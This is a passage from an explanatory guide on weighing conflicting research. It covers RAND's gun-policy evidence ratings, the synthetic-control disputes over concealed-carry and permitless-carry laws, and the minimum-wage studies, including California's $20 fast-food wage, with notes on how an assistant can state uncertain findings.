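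One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented. He agreed that the effects on most crimes were ambiguous but thought the evidence on murder was much clearer, because nearly all the estimates showed a fall, including most of the committee's own. The main exceptions came from models without control variables, which Wilson saw little reason to trust because so many other things affect the murder rate.

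The rest of the committee replied that several of the murder estimates showed a rise and many were not statistically significant. When they limited Lott's trend model to the first five years after adoption, the trend for murder became positive. They agreed that control variables matter, but argued that no statistical test could identify the right set and that researchers who made reasonable choices got different answers.

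In RAND's terms, the committee rated the evidence inconclusive and Wilson saw something like moderate evidence of a fall in murders. RAND now gives its top rating to evidence of a rise. If RAND is right, the committee's judgment has held up much better than Wilson's. Wilson's reasoning can still be sound in other cases. In the trials of clot-dissolving drugs, the combined results were the right guide, even though most of the trials were not significant on their own. But each of those trials had its own patients, while the murder estimates came from largely the same states and years, so a flaw in one was likely to be in the others.

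RAND's top rating also depends on several studies finding effects in the same direction, so this objection could apply to it too. RAND is less vulnerable to it than Wilson was, because its reviewers set aside badly flawed studies, require a second data set, and can draw on two more decades of data and methods. Whether that is enough for shall-issue laws depends on the quality of the studies.

### The case against RAND

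Gun-rights groups object first to the reviews' funding. Lee Williams, a journalist for the Second Amendment Foundation, points out that Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of the billionaires Laura and John Arnold, has paid for the reviews since 2018. His article *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report* cites tax filings showing that the Arnolds gave RAND $2.8 million in 2022, including $1.7 million for gun research, and gave other groups more than $1.8 million for work on the same subject. RAND discloses the funding, but it could still bias the reviews.

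The ratings themselves are better evidence of whether Arnold money swayed the review. RAND paid for the first edition from supporters' gifts and its own income, as Williams acknowledges. That edition had already given the top rating to evidence that child-access laws protect young people, and found moderate evidence that stand-your-ground laws may increase homicides. Arnold money can't explain either finding. It also didn't produce a favourable rating for assault-weapon bans, which many gun-control groups want, and NRA-ILA considers that result all the more telling because of who paid. This defence doesn't cover the shall-issue rating, which rose to "supportive" after the funding began, so a sceptic has to read the studies behind it. In an interview on the site of the funder, Arnold Ventures, project leader Andrew Morral describes safeguards that include independent peer review, comments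 from people with diverse views on guns, and analysis plans registered before the work starts.

The objection is harder to answer when a funder influences a review indirectly, by paying for many studies of one question and few of another. Because RAND counts studies, honest reviewers could then find plenty of evidence about the harms of carrying guns and hardly any about the benefits. Registration and peer review would not fix this, because they apply only to studies that someone carries out.

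Williams is less reliable on what RAND recommends. His list includes advice that all states ban concealed carry, but in 2023 RAND recommended that states with shall-issue or permitless-carry laws consider whether other rules, such as permit requirements or measures against gun theft, could make those laws safer.

Critics can also question which studies RAND includes. The first edition covered only research published since 2003, on the grounds that earlier reviews had dealt with the rest. In 2018, critics could fairly complain that this excluded the 1990s work that had made the case for deterrence. Later searches went back to 1995, and Smart and colleagues list Lott's best-known study, written with David Mustard, among those that meet the conditions for inclusion.

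NRA-ILA goes much further and calls most research on gun control "junk". RAND's Schell, Smart and Morral (2022) make a milder version of the same criticism in *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies*. They discuss four common methodological problems and suggest that poorly chosen methods may explain why researchers with the same data contradict one another. But a critic who dismisses the whole field can't then rely on the findings they like. NRA-ILA relies on studies of the 1994 federal assault-weapon ban to argue that such bans don't work, and those studies faced many of the same difficulties.

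The most serious criticism is that the reviews reveal very little about defensive gun use, which many gun owners care about most. The 2018 edition described research on it as virtually non-existent, and Napoletano reports that the 2026 edition still finds major gaps. TheGunMag, the Second Amendment Foundation's magazine, quotes RAND as saying that, of three studies on stand-your-ground laws and justifiable homicide, two had critical problems and the third found uncertain effects.

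RAND accepts this criticism and attributes the gap to a lack of data. The gap doesn't invalidate the findings on crime. If shall-issue laws deterred many attacks, violent crime should fall, but RAND's reviewers found evidence that it rises. The gap is a bigger problem for homicide counts, since some of the additional killings under a stand-your-ground law may be lawful self-defence. Crime figures also don't show how often someone scares off an attacker without firing, or feels safer with a gun. An assistant that reports the "supportive" rating should add that research can't yet show how these laws affect defensive gun use.

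### Whether the ratings survive later studies

If the grades work, high ratings should hold up better than low ones when new research arrives. RAND's record is encouraging so far. Every type of law that earned the top rating, "supportive," in any edition still had it for at least one outcome in 2026. Child-access laws have had it since 2018, even though the number of studies in the review has tripled. The evidence that stand-your-ground laws increase firearm homicides rose from limited in 2018 to supportive in 2020 and stayed there. Waiting periods were rated moderate for firearm suicides and total homicides in both 2020 and 2026.

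Ratings can also fall. In 2018 the reviewers found moderate evidence that banning gun purchases by people with some forms of mental illness reduces violent crime, but by 2020 they called that evidence limited. This is reassuring in one way, because a scale that only moved upwards would measure how much researchers had published. The fourth edition, by Jose, Morral and colleagues, has an appendix of about 25 pages where readers can check what changed from the third.

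This is still a weak test, because the same organisation gave the earlier and later ratings, and each edition included most of the studies behind the previous rating. A stricter test would fix the ratings at one date and check them only against studies published afterwards, preferably of states that had changed their laws since. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the later studies agreed on direction with 18 of 20 supportive findings, 15 of 20 moderate ones and 11 of 20 limited ones. The labels would then separate more reliable findings from less reliable ones, and an assistant could tell users roughly how often each kind had held up. If the figure were about 15 for all three, the labels would not help users judge which findings were more reliable, however carefully the reviewers had applied the rules.

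Even a good result would show only that the ratings predict what later studies find. If those studies shared a bias with the earlier ones, they could agree with a "supportive" finding that is wrong. A separate team should also rate the same studies without seeing RAND's labels. RAND's series is finished, so someone else will have to do both checks.

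## Can synthetic control settle a dispute? The case of concealed-carry laws

For twenty years, most of the studies behind RAND's top rating for shall-issue laws used regressions, and their results conflicted. Synthetic control seemed to offer a way to resolve the conflict, because researchers choose the comparison states with a published formula rather than by their own judgment. In 2017, three researchers used it and found that violent crime rose substantially after states adopted these laws, but in 2019 two critics used it and found no effect.

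### Building a comparison state

If California changes its gun laws, experts tend to disagree about which other state to compare it with, as *Robust Synthetic Control* (2017) points out. A synthetic California might be 80 per cent New York and 20 per cent Massachusetts. The analyst finds these weights from the years before the law. Let Y₁ₜ be the adopting state's crime rate in year t, and Yᵢₜ the rate in donor state i. The analyst chooses the weights wᵢ that minimise

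(1/L) × Σₜ (Y₁ₜ − Σᵢ wᵢYᵢₜ)²

over the L years before adoption. No weight can be negative, and the weights must sum to one. The estimated effect in any year after adoption is the gap between the real state and the synthetic one:

Y₁ₜ − Σᵢ wᵢYᵢₜ

The limits on the weights prevent extrapolation. If a state has less crime than every donor, no permitted weights will match it, and the analyst can see that the fit is poor. A regression would still produce an estimate. Most donors usually get a weight of zero, so readers can see which few states the result depends on.

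Ohio, which adopted its law in 2004, shows why synthetic control can improve on difference in differences. Ben-Michael, Doucette and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence*, calculated that Ohio's violent-crime rate was 185 per 100,000 below the average of its donor states before the law and 91 below it afterwards. Difference in differences would therefore attribute 94 extra offences per 100,000 to the law. But this gap had been narrowing since about 1994, so the rates in Ohio and the donor states were not moving in parallel. A synthetic Ohio made of Rhode Island (60 per cent), Hawaii (20) and California (20) typically came within 17 offences per 100,000 of the real rate before the law.

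Rhode Island and Hawaii are odd stand-ins for Ohio. The formula matches states on their crime rates, not on the causes of crime, so the comparison is only useful if the states' crime rates would have kept the same relationship after 2004 without the law. A good fit over many years makes that more believable but can't prove it.

### Two perfect fits, two answers

Suppose, with invented figures, that one state adopts a shall-issue law after year 3 and three other states could serve as donors.

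| Violent crimes per 100,000 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting state | 500 | 520 | 510 | 539 |
| Donor A | 400 | 420 | 410 | 400 |
| Donor B | 600 | 620 | 610 | 580 |
| Donor C | 560 | 580 | 570 | 620 |
| Half A, half B | 500 | 520 | 510 | 490 |
| 0.375 of A, 0.625 of C | 500 | 520 | 510 | 537.5 |

An analyst who uses A and B gets a perfect fit. The later gap is 539 − 490 = 49, so the law seems to have raised violent crime by 10 per cent. A critic objects that B hired thousands of police officers just after year 3 and replaces it with C. The fit is again perfect, but the gap is now 1.5 and the effect is 0.3 per cent.

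Both versions match the crime rates before the law exactly, so those rates can't show who is right. If the analyst keeps all three donors, any blend of the two versions also fits perfectly, and the estimate could fall anywhere between 0.3 and 10 per cent. To choose between them, the analyst has to find out what else happened in B and C. A longer record would also help, since two states that moved together for three years may have diverged over twenty.

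Analysts also need to know whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The usual *placebo test* pretends that each donor adopted the law in the same year, builds a synthetic version of it from the other states, and ranks the resulting gaps:

p = (1 + number of donors with a gap at least as large) ÷ (1 + number of donors)

If the adopting state has a bigger gap than all 19 donors, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Only eight states had no shall-issue or permitless law at any time from 1977 to 2014, so a study of one state that used only those eight as donors could not get a p below 1/9, or 0.11. Averaging over many adopting states gives a more sensitive test. Another check, a *placebo in time*, repeats the analysis with an earlier adoption date, when the law should have no effect.

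### From deterrence to a 14 per cent rise

In 1997 Lott and Mustard concluded that shall-issue laws, also called right-to-carry laws, reduced violent crime. Their data covered only 1977 to 1992, and a National Research Council committee later found such estimates too fragile to rely on.

Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017) re-examined the question in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, using data up to 2014. Over the full period, violent crime fell by 42.3 per cent in the states that never adopted such a law and by 4.3 per cent in those that did. A simple regression that allowed for fixed differences between states and for national trends reduced the gap to 20.2 percentage points. Using their preferred regression, which had more control variables, they estimated that the laws raised violent crime by about 9 per cent.

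They then built a synthetic control for each of 33 states that had adopted a law between 1981 and 2007. After ten years, violent crime was 13 to 15 per cent higher than in the synthetic states. One version of the estimates developed like this:

| Years after adoption | Estimated change in violent crime | Placebo p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | 0.94 |
| 3 | +3.6% | 0.22 |
| 5 | +6.9% | 0.09 |
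| 8 | +12.5% | 0.04 |
| 10 | +14.3% | 0.03 |

This result does not depend on a few extreme states. The median effect after ten years was 12.3 per cent, or 11.1 per cent among the 26 states with the best fits. The average also held up with Lott and Mustard's control variables, and when both New York and California were dropped from the donor pool. But the synthetic controls showed no statistically significant effect on murder.

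The main issue between the two teams was whether violent crime in adopting states had followed the same trend as in other states before the laws. It had not in Lott and Mustard's regression, but in Donohue and colleagues' regression the difference between the groups was flat until the year of adoption and then began to grow. Donohue's team has a much stronger case on this point. Its results are good evidence that adopting states did worse on violent crime than similar states. It is harder to establish whether the laws were the reason, and most of the later dispute is about that.

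### Population weights, donor pools and other causes of crime

In 2018 the economist Carlisle Moody and the criminologist Thomas Marvell criticised an older version of this research. They asked whether a regression should give each state its own trend. Without separate trends, an analyst may blame the law for a change in crime that began years earlier, but including them can hide a harm that builds up over a decade. Donohue acknowledged in his reply, *More Gun Carrying, More Violent Crime*, that the question was difficult and recommended synthetic control instead. That seems right, since neither regression is clearly better. Moody and Marvell had also recalculated a standard error, which moved the p-value for an increase in murder to 0.056. Donohue was right that this barely changed the evidence, though calling that evidence "strong" was generous.

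Moody and Marvell (2019), in *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, reported that the newer study's regression result disappeared when they weighted every state equally instead of by population. They also objected that its synthetic controls did not account for the main causes of crime in the years after adoption. When they built their own synthetic controls, they found no significant net effect across the 33 states. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019) replied in the same issue with *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime*.

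In their dispute over population weights, the two sides were partly answering different questions. Moody and Marvell's synthetic controls implied that violent crime rose by 19.5 per cent in Texas and fell by 36 per cent in Wyoming. The simple average of the two is a fall of 8.25 per cent, but weighting by population gives a rise of 18.3 per cent, because Texas has 28 million people and Wyoming about 600,000. Weighting is right for estimating the laws' effect on the average American living under them. But if a law had the same effect everywhere and the model were sound, weighting would make little difference. Donohue and colleagues concede that the discrepancy probably indicates a problem with the regression.

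Another possibility is that the laws do most of their harm in big cities. Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022) used data from 217 cities in *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* and estimated a 20 per cent rise in violent crime in those with more than 250,000 people. In the same cities, gun theft rose by 50 per cent, and the rate at which police solved violent crimes fell by 9 per cent. So the laws could raise crime even if permit holders commit very little of it. These estimates call for some caution because they have changed as the study grew. NBER's *Rights to Carry Concealed Handguns and Urban Crime* (2022) summarised an earlier version, which covered 47 cities and estimated a rise of about 30 per cent in violent crime with firearms after five years.

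The argument about coding errors is easier to judge. In their regressions, Moody and Marvell treated North and South Dakota as never having adopted a law, although both adopted one in 1985. Donohue and colleagues also counted 57 errors in which states were included in the donor pools. Alabama was a possible donor for 26 of the 33 adopting states, which would be a mistake if it already had such a law. There is some doubt about when Alabama adopted its law, but Moody and Marvell used 1975 in one analysis and 2014 in the other, so at least one of those dates must be wrong.

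Idaho shows how much a bad fit can matter. In 1991, the first full year of its law, Idaho had about 290 violent crimes per 100,000 people, while Moody and Marvell's synthetic Idaho had about 500. Ten years later the rates were 243 and 324. Moody and Marvell counted it as a benefit of the law that Idaho was then 25 per cent below its synthetic version, but it had started 42 per cent below. Donohue and colleagues subtract the starting gap and get a rise of 17 percentage points from the same data.

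Donohue's team is right that the law can't have caused a gap that existed before it. But subtracting that gap assumes it would have stayed the same without the law, which is close to the parallel-trends assumption that synthetic control was supposed to relax. The team's own synthetic Idaho started at 344, which is better than 500 but still a poor match for 290. The safest conclusion is that nobody has a good estimate for Idaho.

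Donohue and colleagues also averaged their critics' estimates for individual states, which the critics had not published. The population-weighted average showed violent crime 16.3 per cent higher in the tenth year. This is an effective answer to the claim of no net effect but weak independent confirmation, because the average includes the coding errors and bad fits that Donohue's team had criticised. It also shows a rise of 7.2 per cent in the first year, when Donohue's own estimate was about zero, so some of the 16.3 per cent is probably a gap that was there at the start.

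Moody and Marvell's best objection was about other causes of crime. Weights that match crime rates before 1995 can't adjust for later changes in policing, imprisonment or drug markets. If crime fell in the donor states for reasons unrelated to guns, the adopting states would look worse by comparison. Dropping New York and California addresses this problem for those two states, but not for the other donors. The 33 comparisons are also far from independent, because the same donors tend to recur. Hawaii, for instance, makes up a fifth of synthetic Ohio and over a third of one synthetic West Virginia.

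Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed similar data with newer methods. Three of the five researchers work at Johns Hopkins University's Center for Gun Violence Solutions, so they are unlikely to have wanted to play down the harm. They gave every state equal weight. The estimated effect was near zero for five years, then grew to about 15 per cent after ten years when they measured it in proportional terms. The 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero in every year.

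This result partly supports each side. The estimate of about 15 per cent does not depend on population weights, which weakens Moody and Marvell's case. But the uncertainty is much greater than Donohue's team suggested. When Ben-Michael and colleagues treated the laws as if they had taken effect one to seven years early, they still found "effects" averaging about 20 offences per 100,000, though chance could explain them. That is 5 per cent of a crime rate of 400 per 100,000, so about a third of a 15 per cent rise could be drift that the method failed to remove.

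### Did the laws reduce murder?

In 2022 Moody and Lott revived the deterrence argument, this time about murder. Using data from 1970 to 2014, they reported that shall-issue laws reduced murder by about 6 per cent and permitless carry by more. They also argued that states which adopted shall-issue laws early benefited most, because their permits were easier to get. They made one sound criticism of other research, that analysts should compare adopting states mainly with states where officials still had discretion over permits.

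*Estimating the effect of U.S. concealed carry laws on homicide* (Bondy, Cai and Donohue, 2023) repeats Moody and Lott's analysis using the data and code they published. It reports that one headline figure was a misprint. The published coefficient for permitless carry implied a 14.7 per cent fall in murder, but Moody and Lott's own computer output implied 10 per cent.

Even that figure depended on very little data. Only 18 of the 2,249 state-by-year observations had permitless carry, and 11 of those were from Alaska. Alaska's annual murders fell from 39 to 27 in one four-year stretch, and that drop of 12 deaths would look like a large effect of the law. Bondy and colleagues ran a placebo test 1,000 times, each time assigning imaginary permitless-carry laws to three randomly chosen states. The apparent effect was larger than the estimate for the real laws in 365 of the runs, so the p-value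 was 0.365, whereas Moody and Lott had reported one below 0.01.

The result for shall-issue laws was no longer statistically significant when Bondy and colleagues removed two observations, North Dakota in 1994 and South Dakota in 1992. North Dakota had one murder in 1994, down from 11 the year before. South Dakota had 4 in 1992, compared with 12 the year before and 24 the year after. Moody and Lott measured proportional changes and weighted all states equally, so a chance change in North Dakota counted as much as a real change of the same proportion in California.

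Bondy and colleagues then switched to a newer estimator that corrects for bias when a law's effect differs between states or over time. They estimated that shall-issue laws raised murder by about 2 per cent, with a standard error of about 8 points, which implies a range from roughly a 14 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. Their work clearly shows that Moody and Lott did not establish that the laws reduce murder, but the corrected estimate is not evidence that the laws increase it either. It would also be useful to run the two-observation test on the studies that found harm.

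In a published reply, Moody and Lott called the criticisms "misleading and irrelevant" and presented new estimates (abstract quoted in GunsAmerica's *New Study*). According to AmmoLand's *Study Finds That Constitutional Carry Laws Reduce Murder Rates* (2023), they found that murder fell significantly in the years after adoption, once people had time to get permits. The new estimates include another conventional regression of the type Bondy's team had criticised, so that part of the reply adds little.

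The claim still circulates. *Violent Crime Reduced 15% with Constitutional Carry* (Huffman, 2026) quotes an October 2026 article in which Lott wrote that right-to-carry laws reduce violent crime by about 5 per cent and permitless carry by more than 15 per cent. Moody and Lott's 2022 paper reported estimates of about that size for murder, but no significant effect on other violent crime. An assistant should check which crimes the underlying study measured before repeating the newer claim.

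### Permitless carry

Since 2013, 29 US states have dropped the permit requirement. Few studies separate this change from the earlier move to shall-issue permits. The first to do so found reductions in crime or no clear effect, but they covered few states or relied on annual data.

Two newer studies point to an increase. In *Jumping the Gun*, Parker (2025) compared police agencies in eleven states that dropped the requirement between 2015 and 2019 with agencies elsewhere, using monthly records from two years before each law to one year after it. In the published version (2026), violent crime rose by 7 per cent. Parker also reports, in a summary for the Rockefeller Institute, that assaults with firearms rose by about 12 per cent, while assaults without firearms and property crime did not change significantly. This pattern supports the view that guns were responsible, because a general rise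 in crime should have raised the other offences too.

One reason for doubt is that firearm assaults began to rise before the laws took effect, which counts as a warning sign in a placebo test. Parker thinks that gun owners started carrying as soon as the laws passed, and so measures changes from a year before the laws took effect. This is plausible, since legislatures usually pass such laws months before they take effect and the news spreads quickly. But the data would look much the same if violence was already rising for some other reason. The sample also consists mostly of less urban states with relatively little gun violence, so the result may not apply to Texas or Florida, which adopted their laws later.

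Li and DeSimone (2025), in *The Effect of Permitless Carry Laws on Gun Deaths and Crime*, studied 25 states that adopted permitless carry between 2003 and 2023, and compared the effects with those of shall-issue laws. They estimated that violent crime rose by 6.4 per cent, which is close to Parker's figure, and handgun deaths by 3.4 per cent. They also estimated that thefts rose by 6.8 per cent, or about 103 extra thefts per 100,000 people. That increase seems too large to attribute to permitless carry, even though more guns in cars may well tempt thieves. The estimates may reflect a general rise in crime in the adopting states.

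### Choosing among defensible models

Li and DeSimone helpfully show how their estimate for handgun deaths changes with the model. These are five of the versions they report:

| Model | Extra handgun deaths per 100,000 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model, with cubic state trends | 0.53 | 0.005 |
| Quadratic state trends | 0.36 | 0.086 |
| Quartic state trends | 0.33 | 0.119 |
| Same year effects in all regions | 0.37 | 0.100 |
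| No population weights | 0.59 | 0.014 |

All five show an increase. But a researcher who had chosen quartic trends, which let each state's trend bend one more time, would have reported no significant effect. Criminology offers no basis for choosing the number of bends. The preferred model also gives a larger estimate than most of the alternatives. It may not have been chosen for that reason, but readers should give the lower estimates some weight.

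Synthetic control involves just as many choices. The analyst decides which donors to allow, how many earlier years to match, whether to match other characteristics as well as crime, whether to subtract a starting gap, and how to average the states. If each of these five had only two reasonable options, the study would have 2⁵ = 32 versions. A researcher could find support for almost any view by trying them all and publishing one. Even an honest researcher who tried only one would not know whether the other 31 gave similar results.

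One remedy is to settle the design before estimating anything. Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend planning the study as if it were a randomised trial, by defining the policy, the outcome, the eligible states and the date from which to measure the effect. Such planning would have prevented the confusion over Alabama, but it does not show which of two reasonable designs is better.

Other remedies deal with bad fits. *Augmented synthetic control* uses a second model to predict how far the synthetic state will miss, and subtracts that prediction from the estimate. In its simplest form,

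corrected effect = gap after the law − average gap before it

Before the law, an ordinary synthetic West Virginia, built from Wisconsin and Iowa, missed the real crime rate by 52 per 100,000. The corrected version had to match only West Virginia's trend, not its level, so it could use Colorado, Hawaii and New Mexico, and it missed by 16. These three states had far more crime than West Virginia, so the analyst has to believe that states with different crime levels can still have comparable trends. Ben-Michael and colleagues also describe a *partially pooled* version, which balances the fit for individual states against the fit for their average. This balance matters because errors can cancel in the average. In their data, the average fitted to within 3.6 offences per 100,000, while the typical group of states that adopted in the same year missed by 31.6.

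*Synthetic difference in differences* weights earlier years as well as states, so that the years that best predict later crime count most. *Deregulation of public civilian gun carrying and violent crimes* (Crifasi, McCourt and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to permitless carry. Like the other corrections, the method can improve the match with whatever donors the analyst allows, but it can't identify a donor whose crime rate fell because of new policing.

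A more cautious approach is to consider how far the trends could have departed from parallel, instead of assuming that they were parallel. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) develops a method of this kind and illustrates it with Virginia's right-to-carry law, using Maryland for comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gap between the two states had never changed by more than 20 offences per 100,000 in a comparable period before the law. An estimate of 30 extra offences would then become a range from 10 to 50, which still indicates harm, but an estimate of 15 would become a range from −5 to 35, which does not because it includes zero. The ranges are wide, but they show readers how large an error they would have to assume to reject the result. Sources also disagree about the date of Virginia's law, which is 1989 in the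 paper's illustration and 1995 according to Donohue and colleagues.

### What would settle it, and what an assistant can say now

More analyses of the same fifty states up to 2014 are unlikely to settle the dispute. It would help more if Donohue, Moody and Lott agreed on one design, including the donor pools, adoption dates and weights, and then ran it on data none of them had analysed. None of them could then blame an unwelcome result on the other side's choices. The next section covers experiments that measure how much such choices matter by giving many teams the same data.

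New legal changes could also provide better comparisons. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down New York's rule that applicants must show "proper cause" for a permit, which put pressure on the remaining states with similar rules. The Court set the timing, rather than a rise in crime or a change of governor, which weakens the usual worry about why states choose these laws. But the ruling affected all these states at once, so few places with the old system are left to serve as donors.

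Records of who carries would be even more useful. If the laws raise crime, crime should rise most where carrying and gun theft increase most, and soon after they do. Researchers could check this by comparing counties within a state, since they share the same state laws and courts. If crime rose just as much in counties where hardly anyone got a permit, the case against the laws would be much weaker.

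For now, an assistant can say that shall-issue laws probably raise violent crime, with a rough central estimate of 10 per cent after ten years. The main estimates run from about 9 to 15 per cent, and the most careful reanalysis could not rule out zero, so the assistant should not quote "13 to 15 per cent" as established fact. It can say more firmly that the evidence for a *reduction* in violent crime is poor, because the studies that found one have done badly when other researchers checked them.

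The assistant should be more tentative about murder. RAND gives its top rating to the finding that these laws increase homicides, but Donohue found no significant effect on murder using synthetic controls, and the corrected estimate from Bondy's team is compatible with a sizeable rise or fall. On permitless carry, the assistant can say that two recent studies suggest violent crime rises by 6 or 7 per cent, and that Parker's study covers only the first year after the law.

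## How much do results depend on the analyst? The minimum wage and many-team studies

Researchers disagree about concealed-carry laws partly because they have only fifty states to compare and partly because there are many defensible ways to compare them. It is hard to tell which problem matters more, but an assistant should try, because the two call for different answers. When data are thin, every sensible analysis gives a wide range of possible effects, and the assistant can say that nobody knows yet and that more data would help. When the analysts' choices matter most, studies can report narrow ranges that contradict one another. More data of the same kind won't reconcile them, so the assistant should say which choice leads to the different results.

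The minimum wage is a useful test because US states have raised it so often. In *The Employment Effects of Minimum Wages*, Neumark (2017) describes about a century of research and hundreds of studies, yet calls the debate "intense and unsettled". A shortage of studies therefore can't be the main reason economists still disagree.

### Which states make a fair comparison?

Economists often report an *elasticity*, here the percentage change in employment for each 1 per cent rise in the minimum wage. Neumark, Salas and Wascher (2014), in *Revisiting the Minimum Wage–Employment Debate*, estimated an elasticity near −0.15 for teenagers, so a 10 per cent rise would reduce teenage employment by about 1.5 per cent. Allegretto, Dube and colleagues (2016), in *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies*, used data from 1979 to 2014 and estimated about −0.01, so the same rise would reduce it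 by about 0.1 per cent.

The teams disagree about what would have happened without the increases. According to Equitable Growth's *Credible research designs for minimum wage studies*, by one of Allegretto's co-authors, Neumark's team treats any state as, on average, a good comparison for any other, while Allegretto's team compares only nearby states and allows each state its own trend. Allegretto and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they did this because states with larger increases also differed in the severity of their recessions, the growth of inequality, their politics and their region. If teenage employment was already declining in those states, a national comparison would make the decline look like an effect of the minimum wage. In their 2016 analysis, most of the apparent job loss reflected trends that began before the increases.

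Neumark's team objected that comparing only neighbours discards useful information, and that job losses still appear when the data determine which states to compare. Neumark and Wascher, in their *Reply to "Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies"*, added that close comparisons made little difference to the findings and might not be valid. Allegretto and colleagues had some evidence that close comparisons were valid. Neighbouring counties resembled each other more than distant ones did, and a synthetic control gave a nearby state about seven times the weight of one 2,000 miles away.

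Allegretto's team has the better argument about earlier trends, since a minimum wage increase is unlikely to eliminate many jobs years before it takes effect. But comparisons with nearby states can be misleading too, because workers and customers cross borders. Controlling for separate state trends can hide a slow job loss, which is also a concern with the concealed-carry regressions. An assistant also needs to check which version of a study it is quoting. Neumark and colleagues' 2013 working paper gave an elasticity of −0.3, twice the figure they published a year later.

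### One design, six answers

The debate has since moved to a newer method. Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer (2019) treated 138 state minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016 as separate events, and compared each state that raised its minimum with states that left theirs unchanged in the surrounding years. Jobs paying less than the new minimum disappeared, but almost exactly as many appeared just above it. Dube and Lindner concluded in 2024 that modern studies of this type "correctly show a null effect".

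Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reran the 2019 design on nearly identical data. They counted jobs at every wage level, then varied how they measured employment and whether large states counted for more. These are their estimates of the average change in all jobs over the five years after an increase:

| Measure of employment | States weighted by population | States weighted equally |
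|---|---|---|
| Jobs divided by current population | −0.1% | +0.1% |
| Jobs divided by a fixed population | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| Logarithm of the number of jobs | −0.5% | −1.4% |

All the estimates except those in the top row are statistically significant, although the −0.5 per cent estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first estimate runs from a 0.9 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. For jobs divided by a fixed population with states weighted equally, it runs from a 2.1 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent fall. Each interval excludes the other's central estimate, so someone who read only one could be confident of a result that the other appears to rule out.

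Whether to divide jobs by current or fixed population depends on why the population changed. Suppose a state has 1,000 people and 600 jobs, and after a minimum-wage rise it loses 10 people and 6 jobs. Dividing by current population shows no loss, because there are still 0.6 jobs per person. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez object that this hides jobs the policy destroyed. They are right if the higher minimum wage drove people away. But if people left because of housing costs, many of those jobs would have disappeared anyway, and dividing by a fixed population wrongly attributes their loss to the minimum wage.

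Another reason to be cautious about the larger losses is that, in the −1.3 per cent version, nearly two-thirds of the lost jobs paid at least $5 an hour more than the new minimum. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that a higher minimum can close whole firms, including their better-paid jobs. But those jobs could also have disappeared because the states' economies weakened for other reasons. Their restaurant results are more convincing, because the minimum wage directly affects many restaurant workers. All 18 versions showed a significant fall in restaurant jobs, of between 0.9 and 2.0 per cent.

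### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025), in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, compared fast-food employment in California and the rest of the country between September 2023 and September 2024. California's fell by 2.7 per cent relative to the rest of the country, or 3.2 per cent after they adjusted for earlier trends, and their median estimate was a loss of 18,000 jobs. A revised version, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, added a second year and a second data source. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same two sources, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI). Some of Dube's figures below come from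 Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*.

| Estimate | Data | Change in fast-food jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | QCEW | −3% |
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | QWI | −1.5% |
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | Both | About −3.5% |
| Dube, ordinary comparison | QCEW | −1.4% |
| Dube, reweighted comparison | QCEW | −0.3% |
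| Dube, 16 versions | QWI | −0.6% to +1.7% |

Part of the gap comes from how the teams allowed for California's earlier growth. Fast-food employment had been growing slightly faster there than elsewhere, according to Reason's *Minimum Wage*. Clemens's team assumed that this trend would have continued and adjusted for it, which made the estimated loss larger. Dube gave more weight to states whose fast-food employment had followed a similar path and assumed that California's would have changed as theirs did, which made the estimated loss smaller. Both methods are reasonable. Idaho makes up 61 per cent of Dube's comparison and Utah 22 per cent, so his estimate depends heavily on whether anything unusual happened to fast food in those two states.

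The data sources also count jobs differently. The QCEW counts everyone paid during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Suppose a restaurant has 20 posts, and two workers leave and are replaced within that period. It reports 22 employees. If higher pay means that only one leaves, it reports 21, although it still has 20 posts. Dube found that the share of workers leaving each quarter fell by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points. With fortnightly pay periods, that would reduce the QCEW count by at most 0.5 to 0.9 per cent even if no posts were lost. Lower turnover could therefore explain part of the 1.5-point gap that Clemens's team found between the sources after one year, but not why both showed a fall of about 3.5 per cent after two years. Dube's QWI data ended in December 2024, nine months after the law took effect, so those estimates would miss any later losses.

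Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, one of Allegretto's co-authors, used yet another set of data, including job postings and mobile-phone locations. Fortune (2026) reports that Reich found an 11 per cent rise in weekly pay, no fall in employment and a price rise of about 1.5 per cent. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, estimated that prices for all food eaten away from home rose by 3.3 to 3.6 per cent in four Californian metropolitan areas. That category includes restaurants the law didn't cover, where prices probably rose less, so the gap between the two price estimates may be larger than it looks.

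The California Governor's Office nevertheless announced "ZERO job loss" in the headline of *What Fox News won't report* (2026). This implied a false consensus, since Clemens's team had reported a loss nine months earlier. An assistant would also imply a false consensus if it presented the figure of 18,000 lost jobs as established.

The two sides disagree less about total pay. The largest job loss in the 2025 paper, as quoted by the California Globe, was 3.9 per cent, alongside a pay rise of about 8 per cent. Even with that loss, fast-food workers as a group would have earned nearly 4 per cent more (1.08 × 0.961 = 1.038). Whether the higher total pay is worth the lost jobs is a value judgement.

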